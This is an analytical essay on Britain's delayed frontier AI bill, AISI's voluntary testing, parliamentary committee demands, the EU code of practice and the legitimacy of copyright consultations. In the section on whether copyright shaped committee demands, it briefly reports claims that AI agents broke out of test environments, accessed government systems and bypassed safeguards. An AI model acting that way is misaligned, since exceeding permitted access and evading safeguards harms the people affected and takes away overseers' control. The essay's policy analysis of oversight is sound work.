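In the July 2024 King's Speech, which set out the government's plans for the session of Parliament, ministers said they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. They did not list an AI bill for that session, but according to later press reports, they planned to introduce a short one within months. It would have required companies to hand over their most advanced models for testing by the AI Security Institute (AISI), which already tested some models by agreement. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the law would make those agreements binding.

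The short bill did not appear. In February 2025 *The Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed it to align with the new Trump administration, which was hostile to AI regulation. The same month Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris. The bill, as reported, still did not cover copyright.

By June ministers wanted a much bigger bill. Hockley (2025), in *UK delays AI bill at pivotal moment*, cites reports that it would be "comprehensive", would include copyright rules for AI companies and would not be ready until the following summer. Ministers had a reason to let this be known then, because it gave them an answer to peers who wanted legislation. The Lords had defeated them over training data for the fifth time on 4 June, and MPs were due to debate the Data (Use and Access) Bill again on 10 June. But the concessions Chris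 Bryant confirmed that day did not include an AI bill, so Parliament had no formal promise to hold ministers to.

In March 2026 the press reported a further delay and gave copyright as one of the causes. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) found no dedicated AI bill in the King's Speech on 13 May, which was consistent with those reports. AI came up in a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let businesses test new products in real settings under controlled conditions. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, called the missing bill conspicuous. Ministers had promised legislation on powerful models in 2024 but dropped that promise in 2026.

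### How much of the delay was due to copyright?

Ministers had been postponing the frontier AI bill for most of a year before the first reports, in June 2025, that it would cover copyright. Copyright could therefore have held the bill up only during the next nine months or so, until 18 March 2026, when ministers gave up their preferred option on copyright and went back to gathering evidence. That left them with almost nothing to put in the copyright half of a bill. If copyright had been the main obstacle, they could then have gone ahead with the safety half, but they had not done so by December.

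Copyright probably mattered during those nine months. Sections 135 and 136 of the Data (Use and Access) Act gave ministers until 18 March 2026 to publish their evidence and proposals, and it would have been odd to introduce copyright clauses before publishing them. The King's Speech came only eight weeks after that deadline, leaving very little time to agree and draft a contested law. This makes the March reports believable, but the link is inferred from the timetable, and there is no sign that a minister told Parliament that copyright was delaying the safety bill.

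The dispute may also have discouraged ministers from introducing an AI bill, though any such effect would leave no record. Peers had repeatedly defeated the government with amendments to an unrelated data bill. Any minister planning an AI bill would have expected the same peers to propose the same amendments again, and might well have preferred to avoid that.

The rival explanations cover more of the period:

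- **Alignment with the United States.** This was the reported reason for the first delay, before copyright came into it. It also fits what ministers have said since. On 6 December 2026 Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC that the problem with a legal step would be losing access to frontier models, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*.
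- **Fear of losing investment.** In December 2025 the AI minister replied to a Commons debate on AI safety. The transcript from Parallel Parliament (2025) shows him turning early on to growth, with new AI growth zones and more computing power for researchers. This is weak evidence of motive, but it suggests that ministers thought about safety and investment together.
- **Changes of minister.** Kyle left the job in September 2025 and Liz Kendall replaced him. By the autumn of 2026 Britain had a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, who had moved AI policy to Kanishka Narayan at the Cabinet Office. Turnover on this scale would slow down any bill. It cannot explain the first delay, though, because Kyle was in charge throughout.

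*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites some evidence on whether strict rules keep models out of a country. The Centre for the Governance of AI found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Britain had no AI law, so its 7% must have other causes, perhaps data protection or online safety rules, or the companies' priorities. The EU has an AI Act, yet its figure is only four percentage points higher. This simple comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one law, but it does not suggest that a short British testing law would cut the country off from new models.

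Copyright appears to have been a secondary cause of the safety bill's delay, probably adding some months. Concern about the United States predated copyright's inclusion in the plan and continued after the copyright half was dropped.

### AISI's lack of powers

Without a bill, companies can still refuse testing by AISI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI cannot compel anyone to share a model and relies on developers' goodwill. Ministers have tended to present this voluntary arrangement as a success. In May 2026, one told MPs that AISI was among the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, giving Anthropic's Mythos as an example, according to the debate on Westminster Brief.

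That November, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) set out the limits of relying on goodwill. AISI has no guarantee of seeing a model before release or of hearing about an incident. If it judges a model unsafe and the developer disagrees, the developer can still release it.

According to Constantin, *The Guardian* reported that officials fear AISI could lose its early access to American tools if a law created a new regulator. A company may well be more open with a friendly tester than with a body that can punish it. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow.

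Leaving testing with AISI and giving another body the power to punish companies could reduce the risk. But if that body could act on AISI's findings, companies would still consider this before sharing a model. A legal duty to share models would make AISI less dependent on companies' goodwill, at least for models they wanted to sell in Britain.

### What two committees asked for in 2026

Two parliamentary committees called for much tougher rules on AI developers in the autumn of 2026. The Joint Committee on Human Rights reported on 14 September, after an inquiry launched in July 2025. It recommended a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator and bans on the most dangerous uses. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) describes the proposed regulator as having strong enforcement powers and covering the entire AI supply chain.

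The committee's main complaint about developers is that they can pass legal liability on to the organisations that use their systems. A council or an employer that buys an AI tool usually knows less about it than the company that made it, and has less power to prevent harm. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 recommendations, including due diligence duties for both developers and the organisations that deploy their systems.

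The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November. It concentrated on frontier models and listed ten gaps in the UK's framework:

1. no definition of acceptable harms and risks;
2. no statutory powers of access to models;
3. no independent verification of safety claims;
4. too few controls on how companies train, contain and use models internally before release;
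5. no proof of safety before release;
6. no mandatory reporting of incidents;
7. no power to restrict or halt deployment;
8. too few safeguards for irreversible releases, such as open-weight models that anybody can download;
9. inadequate liability and redress;
10. too little protection for whistleblowers.

Several of these resemble demands right holders had been making since 2024. The table's first column combines the demands of various right holders, not all of whom wanted everything in it.

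| Demand | Copyright campaign | Business committee | Human rights committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Which works developers copied, and how they got them | Safety evidence before release; reports of incidents | More transparency, since people often do not know that AI is affecting them |
| Independent checking | Somebody able to check what developers say about their training data | Access to models and verification of safety claims | Prior approval for high-risk activities |
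| Regulator with sanctions | A body that can fine developers | A legal power to restrict or halt deployment | A new AI regulator and strong sanctions |
| Market access | British copyright rules for any model offered here, wherever it was trained | Safeguards that apply before release | Bans on the most dangerous uses |
| Redress | Enough information to sue or to ask for a fee | Better rules on liability | An effective remedy, with responsibility on those best able to prevent harm |

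The demands in the copyright and frontier AI debates are most alike on independent checking, because in both the developer has the evidence and outsiders have to take its word. They differ more on disclosure. Right holders want to know what material a company has already copied, whereas the business committee wants to know what a finished model can do and what has gone wrong with it. A complete list of the books in a training set would reveal little about whether a model could break into a government computer.

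### Did the copyright dispute shape these demands?

Neither the business committee nor the Joint Committee on Human Rights connects its proposals with the copyright dispute in its summary, and neither gives copyright a chapter. Copyright is also not among the business committee's ten gaps. The Joint Committee names four other committees whose work on AI it considers important, including the Lords committee on AI weapons. The Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which had reported on AI and copyright six months earlier, is not one of the four, though it may be among the unnamed "others".

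The business committee gives a different reason for acting. Its members write that AI agents have recently damaged trust in AI by breaking out of test environments, accessing government systems and bypassing safeguards. Burnham gave a similar reason when senior MPs questioned him on 30 November, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). He said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber-attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. He also quoted a letter in which AISI warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

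Burnham credited his new position on AI to AISI, other national leaders and his conversations with the AI companies, some of which had told him that intervention was needed. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, said that Burnham's principles echoed many of those in *Guardrails for growth*. Neither mentioned copyright in this exchange. Burnham's own account is better evidence of what influenced him than a similar list of demands, although politicians do not always know or admit their influences.

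The copyright dispute and the plans for a frontier AI law had some smaller links. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, questioned Google and OpenAI about copyright in 2025 and wrote to Narayan about AI safety in 2026. The Lords Communications and Digital Committee argued in March 2026 that regulators needed details of training data to assess risks as well as to help creators. This gave a demand from the copyright dispute a safety purpose, but the business committee did not include training data among its ten gaps.

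The two debates probably also drew on the same older models. Medicines regulators ask for evidence before a product goes on sale, and the EU's AI Act already applied market-access rules to AI. Anyone who wanted to control a powerful foreign company would have found these precedents without reading a copyright consultation. At most, the evidence supports the conclusion that the dispute made MPs and peers more familiar with the problem of checking developers' claims.

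### The EU's separate chapters

The EU put copyright and safety in the same law but let companies deal with them separately. Its AI Act places duties on the providers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how they can comply. The code has three chapters:

- **Transparency.** Providers document how they built the model and what it can do.
- **Copyright.** Providers adopt a copyright policy, do not get round paywalls, keep their crawlers away from known piracy sites, obey machine-readable opt-outs, try to prevent infringing output and give right holders somewhere to complain.
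- **Safety and security.** Providers assess severe risks such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control, bring in outside evaluators in many cases, and report serious incidents.

The first two chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models. The third is only for those whose models are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

When the European Commission published its list of signatories in August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the whole code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the copyright provisions as overreach. Meta did not sign, complaining that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

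Most of the large Western developers were willing to accept the EU code's copyright and safety commitments together, including OpenAI and Google, which had argued for looser copyright law in Britain. They gave up little on copyright, because the EU already had a TDM exception with an opt-out. xAI's decision to sign only the safety chapter is more informative for Britain. If the code had been a single document, xAI would have had to choose between accepting copyright commitments it disliked and rejecting safety commitments it said it supported.

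xAI did not sign the copyright chapter of the EU's code of practice, but the AI Act still requires it to have a copyright policy and to show in some other way that it complies. The EU lets companies sign the code's chapters separately while keeping the duties in one law, enforced by the Commission's AI Office.

### One law or two?

There are practical reasons to cover copyright and frontier AI safety in a single British law. A developer that tracks where each training file came from could use the same records to answer a novelist who asks about her book and a regulator who asks whether a model learned from dangerous virology papers. One regulator could employ engineers who understand both subjects. Parliamentary time is also scarce, and a government that passes one AI law may not return to the subject for years.

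A single law covering both copyright and safety might also attract more votes. Peers defeated the government over training data by as many as 171 votes, a far stronger showing in Parliament than supporters of a safety law had managed by then. Musicians and newspapers could bring public attention to a bill that would otherwise interest mainly specialists. If a safety law passed on its own, right holders would risk ministers considering AI dealt with and moving on.

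The case for separate laws on copyright and AI safety testing is that they would affect different groups of companies and are not equally ready for legislation. A testing duty would apply to a few very large companies, most of them American or Chinese, while copyright rules also affect small British firms. Ministers had some reason to wait for foreign court rulings before changing copyright law, but waiting does not help a safety regulator decide whether it should see a model before release.

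Ministers have already tried the combined approach on paper, reportedly joining AI safety and copyright in June 2025. The safety bill then had to wait for the copyright policy process, which ended in March 2026 without a decision. A single bill with separate parts, like the EU's code, would not have prevented this, because the government has to settle every part of a bill before introducing it.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants one AI bill and one new regulator, though its concern is human rights rather than copyright. But the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks no single approach is sufficient. It suggests five that would work together, including targeted laws, a general duty on developers to prevent harm and a framework of digital rights. It also wants the government to explain how existing and new laws will fit together.

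On this evidence, two laws seem better than one, with the safety law first. The safety law could require the largest developers to keep records of their training data, without settling who may copy what or at what price. If ministers later legislated on copyright disclosure, the records would already exist. A narrow bill would also be easier to protect from copyright amendments, since peers are supposed to keep their amendments relevant to the bill. The main drawback is that right holders would lose the leverage of a bill that the government badly wanted to pass. Ministers could reduce that drawback by setting a date for a decision on disclosure, which they have so far avoided doing.

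### The Burnham government's position

Burnham's ministers have sent mixed signals about legislation. In September Narayan told Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* on 8 October that the government was struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

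Four days later Narayan gave a speech at Imperial College London, published in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He said, "We will legislate wherever necessary." He also described the factory inspectorate of 1833, which Parliament created, with only four inspectors, because earlier laws to protect children had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. This history is a good argument for giving regulators more capacity, and it applies equally to the copyright rules for which ministers had declined to appoint a regulator.

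Soon afterwards the government tabled a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Smith, who opposes the clause, it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require developers to test their models and sanction those that refused. It could cover a developer as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model. If Smith is right about its breadth, ministers were using a cyber security law to seek, with little debate, some of the powers that the abandoned short bill would have contained. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill had not become law by the end of November.

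*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails that Burnham set out on 30 November. Humans must be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public must be confident that AI is a force for good and is kept out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham wants other countries to agree to these guardrails in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, and has asked companies to be transparent and work with AISI. The announcement does not include an AI bill.

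Reynolds was much clearer on 6 December. Constantin reports him as saying that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty, and that no single country could pass such a law on its own. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law and expecting the risks to disappear. His position is hard to reconcile with the October clause, unless ministers want a power to demand tests in particular cases and object only to a general duty. It is also at odds with the EU's decision to pass such a law, though the EU is a much larger market than Britain.

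Byrne replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Right holders had made much the same argument about models trained abroad, and ministers had similarly answered that developers might withdraw. Burnham's four guardrails don't cover training data or payment for the people whose work went into it.

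## What the consultations imply for the legitimacy of rules on frontier developers

Ministers cannot write good rules for frontier developers without the developers' help, because the companies hold most of the evidence about what their models can do. Some people will therefore suspect that the companies wrote the rules for themselves. Ministers' dealings with many of the same companies over copyright may strengthen or weaken that suspicion.

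A rule is legitimate, as the term is used here, if people have good reason to accept it even when they would have preferred a different one. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from citizens taking part and the government responding to them, from output legitimacy, which comes from policies that work. Vivien Schmidt of Boston University developed a third kind, throughput legitimacy, which depends on the quality of the process in between. In *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, Schmidt and Wood (2019) judge it by whether decision-makers are accountable and the process is transparent, inclusive and open.

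Scharpf thought that good results could make up for little participation, and that more participation could make up for poor results. Schmidt and Wood argue that a good process cannot make up for a lack of either, although a bad process can cast doubt on both. They were writing about the European Union, but the point also applies to a British safety law. People would have reason to distrust even an effective law if ministers drafted it in private with the companies.

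### How the two rounds score

| | First round, 2021–23 | Second round, 2024–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Input: who was heard | Weak. Ministers had 88 written submissions and chose the option furthest from what most right holders wanted | Good for organised groups, poor for everybody else |
| Throughput: how fairly and openly it ran | Weak. Ministers chose with almost no figures and did not explain why they had passed over an opt-out | Mixed. Officials read every reply and explained their counting, but ministers had already named a favourite |
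| Output: whether the rules work | Weak. Neither the exception nor the voluntary code appeared | Weak so far. No disclosure rule, and no date for deciding on one |

The second round was better mainly because ministers learned from it. On 13 January 2026 Lisa Nandy, then culture secretary, told the Lords Communications and Digital Committee that opt-outs had raised problems ministers had not anticipated or fully understood before they consulted. She also thought the later working groups, which brought technology companies and creators together, had produced a much richer conversation.

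The same hearing is the best evidence for rating the consultations poorly on output. A peer asked whether disclosure of training data would be mandatory once ministers had found a workable scheme. Nandy replied, "We have previously given a commitment that we will legislate for that." She said she was open to challenge but had not yet heard a reason not to legislate. Nine weeks later the UK Government proposed only best practice. Ministers are entitled to change their minds, but a right holder who had relied on Nandy's answer would have good reason to be cautious about the next commitment.

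### Naming a favourite first

Complete Music Update's *Technology Secretary Liz Kendall ready to reset discussion on AI* (2025) reports creators' complaint that ministers seemed to back an exception before the 2024 consultation even opened. Two days after it closed, Peter Kyle insisted that he was "really open minded", according to LBC's *Tech Secretary will not be ‘forced’ to choose one side* (2025). Kyle later regretted naming a preferred option, which Nandy told the Lords committee had been "a mistake" and Liz Kendall called "probably the wrong approach".

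When ministers have a preference, stating it is more honest and gives respondents a definite plan to examine. The campaign of February 2025 was probably more effective because it had a single plan to attack. The bigger mistake was to prefer an option that nobody had shown could work. Almost 13 months after ministers announced it, Nandy told peers that "we do not have a workable opt-out proposal on the table".

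### Who met whom

Critics also said that technology companies had better access to the government. Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* reports that ministers held 90 meetings with executives from Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft between July and December 2024. City AM's *Peter Kyle hits back at claims Labour is too close* gives a total of 161 meetings with the industry when senior civil servants are included. Tech.eu's *UK Tech Minister “too cosy” with Google and Amazon* (2025) reports that Kyle had 15 meetings with seven American technology companies or their representatives in the first quarter of 2025, up from ten in the previous quarter. The consultation was open for most of that first quarter.

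These totals cover every subject, including data centres, public services and online safety. Tech.eu does not list copyright as the purpose of any meeting, although a meeting about "the UK's AI policy" could easily have covered it. Kyle's department said it made "no apologies" for talking to a sector that employs nearly two million people.

Lord Vallance gave peers a count of meetings that were specifically about copyright and AI, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It is a best estimate and covers officials, not ministers. Added up by period, it gives a different picture:

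| Period | With creative industries | With AI companies | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to November 2024, before the consultation | 31 | 14 | 4 |
| December 2024, when it opened | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| January and February 2025, while it was open | 17 | 20 | 11 |
| Total | 52 | 39 | 17 |

Before the government chose its preferred option, officials met the creative industries more than twice as often as they met AI companies, so the claim that it listened only to technology firms is wrong. The culture department's ministers also held roundtables and individual meetings with creative organisations about the consultation, according to an answer by Chris Bryant published on Parallel Parliament. But Kyle, the technology secretary, was the minister most closely associated with the plan, and he met technology companies often. They plausibly had easier access to him, though this is hard to prove from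 lists of meetings.

The public records also have gaps. Vallance said departments do not routinely publish minutes of officials' meetings. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2025) records that the department released only part of the information after a request for the briefings for five of Kyle's early meetings. Political advisers do not have to declare meetings with companies. Eastern Eye's *Starmer adviser Varun Chandra met US tech firms in private talks* describes 16 private meetings over a year between the prime minister's business adviser and large technology firms, with AI regulation among the subjects.

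### What 81% can and cannot show

In the March 2026 report, 81% of respondents preferred licensing in all cases and 3% preferred the opt-out plan. TechRadar's *The UK government gets it spectacularly wrong on AI* presented the 3% as the share of "the public" who agreed with the government. IPWatchdog's *Respondents to UK AI Consultation Overwhelmingly Want AI Companies to License Copyrighted* (2025) more carefully described the earlier figure of 88% as a share of those who responded online.

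Respondents chose themselves, so the share of them who opposed the government's plan may differ from the share among everyone with a view. Suppose a million people have a view on AI training and are split exactly in half. If 1% of opponents and 0.25% of supporters reply, the government gets 5,000 replies against its plan and 1,250 in favour, and truthfully reports that 80% of respondents were opposed. More replies would not help. A random sample of 11,520 people would usually be accurate to within about one percentage point, but that calculation does not work for volunteers.

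Template letters matter less than one might expect. About 3,000 replies used them. If all of those backed licensing, removing them would cut support for it from 81% to roughly 74%. The true number of templates may be higher, but even if half of all replies had been templates in favour of licensing, about 62% of the rest would also have supported it. People who send templates still have an opinion, though repeated copies give officials no new arguments.

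The count does show that many creators were motivated to object to the plan and very few people to defend it. Kendall reminded the Lords committee that many AI companies had not supported it either, and their lack of support was a better reason to drop the opt-out than the percentage.

### What surveys found

Surveys with balanced samples measure public opinion better than consultations do, and on copyright they show the same preference by smaller margins. InPublishing's *Cambridge University Press & Assessment releases survey results* reports a YouGov survey of 2,221 adults, paid for by Cambridge, in which 67% wanted companies to pay for creators' content they had used and 9% did not.

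*UK Compass* reports on a YouGov survey of 2,911 adults in December 2025 that asked people to choose between two statements. Seventy percent chose the statement that AI companies should need creators' explicit permission and compensate them, while 17% chose the statement that AI companies needed lawful access to copyrighted material to keep Britain competitive. The report presents the 17% as support for the government's opt-out plan, but neither statement mentioned an opt-out. It also advises campaigners on how to win support for regulation, so its interpretations should be read more cautiously than its figures.

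Several other surveys asked about trust and regulation:

- The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* covers a survey by that institute, which studies the social effects of AI, and the Alan Turing Institute. National Technology News' *72% of UK public say new laws would ‘boost comfort’ with AI* has more of the results.
- CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* and Mr Branding (2025) report a later poll by the Ada Lovelace Institute.
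- Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* used the polling company Ipsos.
- Horton (2025), in *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns*, describes a poll by Opinium for the innovation charity Nesta.

| Survey | Fieldwork and sample | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing Institutes | November 2024; 3,513 | 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI; 88% thought it important that government or regulators could stop a product that risked serious harm |
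| Tony Blair Institute and Ipsos | May to June 2025; 3,727 | 39% saw AI as more of a risk to the economy, 20% as more of an opportunity |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | September 2025; 1,928 | 89% backed an independent regulator with enforcement powers; 84% feared the government would put its partnerships with large technology companies before the public interest; 59% did not trust the government, and 51% did not trust those companies to act in the public's interest |
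| Nesta and Opinium | Published December 2025; over 2,000 | 40% trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly; 41% thought AI was dangerous and should not be used there |
| *UK Compass* | December 2025; 2,911 | 80% distrusted the government's ability to control AI; 78% wanted it to have powers to investigate, audit and halt risky systems, and 10% trusted leading companies to manage safety voluntarily |

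Most people in these surveys want the state to regulate AI but do not trust it to do so well. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, a review of American and British research, found much the same pattern.

GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* warns that the exact percentages in such surveys depend on the wording. The 78% were choosing between government powers and voluntary management by the companies. Neither statement mentioned the drawback ministers cite, that developers might release models late in Britain or keep them out. The Ada Lovelace Institute's September poll came closer. According to *UK Compass*, 89% put safety ahead of speed even if that slowed development. But slower development is abstract, and people might answer differently if they expected to lose a tool they used every day.

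### Will the episode weaken later rules?

The copyright consultations could make rules on frontier developers seem less legitimate. To write those rules, ministers would consult the developers about which tests are feasible, what information is dangerous to publish and how much the rules would cost. The public could not check most of the answers. People who remember that ministers first sided with developers on copyright might then assume they had done so again. Democracy for Sale reported that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had agreed to act as an industry "sense check" on AI legislation and safety. That may be a sensible use of an expert, but it is also the kind of arrangement suspicious voters would expect.

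In a focus group for *UK Compass*, an NHS clinician described Labour's policy on AI as "a position that was written by the tech industry". The 84% who expect the government to favour its technology partners seem to share this worry.

None of these figures connects distrust with copyright, so they are weak evidence that the consultations caused it. The share of people who said laws would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62% to 72% between two editions of the Ada Lovelace and Turing survey. But according to NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, it carried out the second survey in November 2024, a month before the second copyright consultation opened, so that consultation cannot have caused the rise. It may have confirmed an existing suspicion among creators and their supporters, but most other people probably never heard of it.

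On the opposite view, the episode should reassure people, and surprise any voter who thinks technology companies always get what they want. The government proposed a change that powerful companies wanted, then gave way when the people who would lose by it objected. This happened under two different parties, and Kyle's 15 meetings did not save the plan.

This is a fair reply to the strongest claims of industry control, but it overstates the effect of the consultations. In the first round, ministers changed their minds because of a campaign and a critical Lords report rather than the consultation. In the second, defeats in the Lords mattered as well as the replies. Both times the pressure stopped a change, and it has not yet produced a new duty on developers. This is a serious limitation for safety, where the public would usually need ministers to act. A government that retreats whenever an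 organised group objects could just as easily retreat from a testing law when developers object.

### Does the lesson transfer to safety?

The copyright dispute is mostly about private rights and how income is divided. A photographer knows she owns her pictures, and she has a trade body to write to ministers for her. In a dispute like this, the government can reasonably give a lot of weight to what the affected groups say they want.

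Frontier safety is harder to consult on than copyright because the people at risk cannot identify themselves in advance or organise. If a model helped somebody shut down a hospital's computers, the victims would be whoever happened to need treatment that week. Developers know who they are and can organise, so a safety consultation might get its most detailed replies from the companies it proposed to regulate, with a much weaker counterweight than newspapers and record labels provided on copyright.

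People do organise around dangers they can picture. Two days after meeting Amazon and Meta in July 2024, Kyle met Bereaved Families for Online Safety, according to the log that DSIT published. In 2026 a consultation on children's lives online had received more than 45,000 responses with about six weeks still to run (UK government, *PM calls social media companies into Downing Street*, 2026), four times the total for the copyright consultation. The risks of frontier AI are harder to picture, because very few people have watched a safety test on an unreleased model, whereas parents can see their children using a phone.

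Counting replies is also a poor way to answer some of the questions. Public preferences should carry weight on whether creators should be paid, because that is largely a matter of values. But whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen is a matter of fact, which 11,000 letters would not settle. The public can still say how much risk it will accept and who should decide.

A safety regulator will also have to keep some evidence confidential, so its process can never be as open as a dispute over training data could be. A developer can tell a novelist whether it copied her book without endangering anybody, but a full account of how a model helped with a cyber-attack might show others how to repeat it.

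These differences make output legitimacy more important for safety rules. If tests visibly stop a dangerous product, people may forgive a process they could not fully see. Parker (2025) argues along these lines in *Great public expectations* that AI must be "safe before sale" for the public to have confidence in it. But success is hard to see, because when a safety rule prevents a disaster, companies can say that it would not have happened anyway.

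A frontier law would also start with an advantage in input legitimacy, because Labour promised binding rules in its 2024 manifesto. By the end of 2026, the longer-term risk was that voters would see the lack of a bill as a broken promise.

Copyright and AI safety overlap most clearly on training data, where creators and safety campaigners could use the same disclosure rule. When the Lords committee questioned Kendall and Nandy in January 2026, X's chatbot Grok had recently produced intimate images of women and children without their consent. The chair, Baroness Keeley, described an emerging view that nobody could fully assess such risks without detailed knowledge of a model's training data. Lord Knight then asked whether the scandal made disclosure more urgent. Kendall answered mainly about new criminal offences and said that protecting women and children was her first concern.

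### Choices for a safety consultation

It would be more honest for the government to say plainly that it intends to regulate frontier developers, and to consult on how. Ministers could instead publish the options and the tests they will use to choose between them, and state no preference until they have read the replies. One objection is that Labour has already promised binding rules, so ministers would be pretending to have no preference. Another is that people give vague answers when the options are vague.

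They could also publish every contact about the proposal, with names and subjects, while the consultation is open, including the contacts of officials and political advisers. Companies might then say less, especially about weaknesses in their models. The department could describe sensitive subjects in general terms or publish them later, though outsiders would have to trust that those entries were accurate.

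The government could also improve consultations by reporting replies by type of respondent, showing how many came from templates, and surveying a random sample of the public at the same time. The survey should mention the likely drawbacks of rules, such as later access to new models. But most people have never thought about how to test an AI model, so their answers may mean little. A randomly chosen panel that spent several weekends questioning experts would give better answers, though whoever picked the experts would have a lot of influence over the result.

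Officials would have to seek out people who will not submit written responses. The consultation on children's lives online included sessions with more than 80 organisations, among them schools and charities. For a consultation on frontier safety, officials might invite hospitals, water companies and local councils, which would have to cope with an attack. The objection is that the government would be choosing who speaks for the public, and might choose people who agree with it.

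Developers should give as much of their evidence as possible on the record. The Joint Committee on Human Rights heard from major technology firms, regulators and campaigners over ten oral sessions and received more than 70 written submissions. A committee of MPs and peers cannot easily judge secret technical evidence, so an independent body would have to read that evidence and publish its conclusions. In January, Viscount Colville suggested a similar arrangement for copyright, in which a regulator or the AI Security Institute would hold developers' training data and right holders could ask whether their work was in it. Kendall said she was open to suggestions, but thought Ofcom had "enough on its plate".

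AISI has the expertise to do this for safety, but it relies on developers' goodwill, and few people know what it is. In *UK Compass*, 54% had no opinion of it. Independent regulators had the highest net favourability of any institution in the survey, at plus 26 points, while AISI was at minus eight. The government could make AISI more independent or give the job to a regulator, which would need time to hire the necessary staff.

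Finally, ministers could set a date by which they must either publish a decision with reasons or explain to Parliament why they are not ready. AI changes quickly and a deadline can force a bad choice, as the rushed decision of 2022 suggests, but this deadline would not commit them to legislating.
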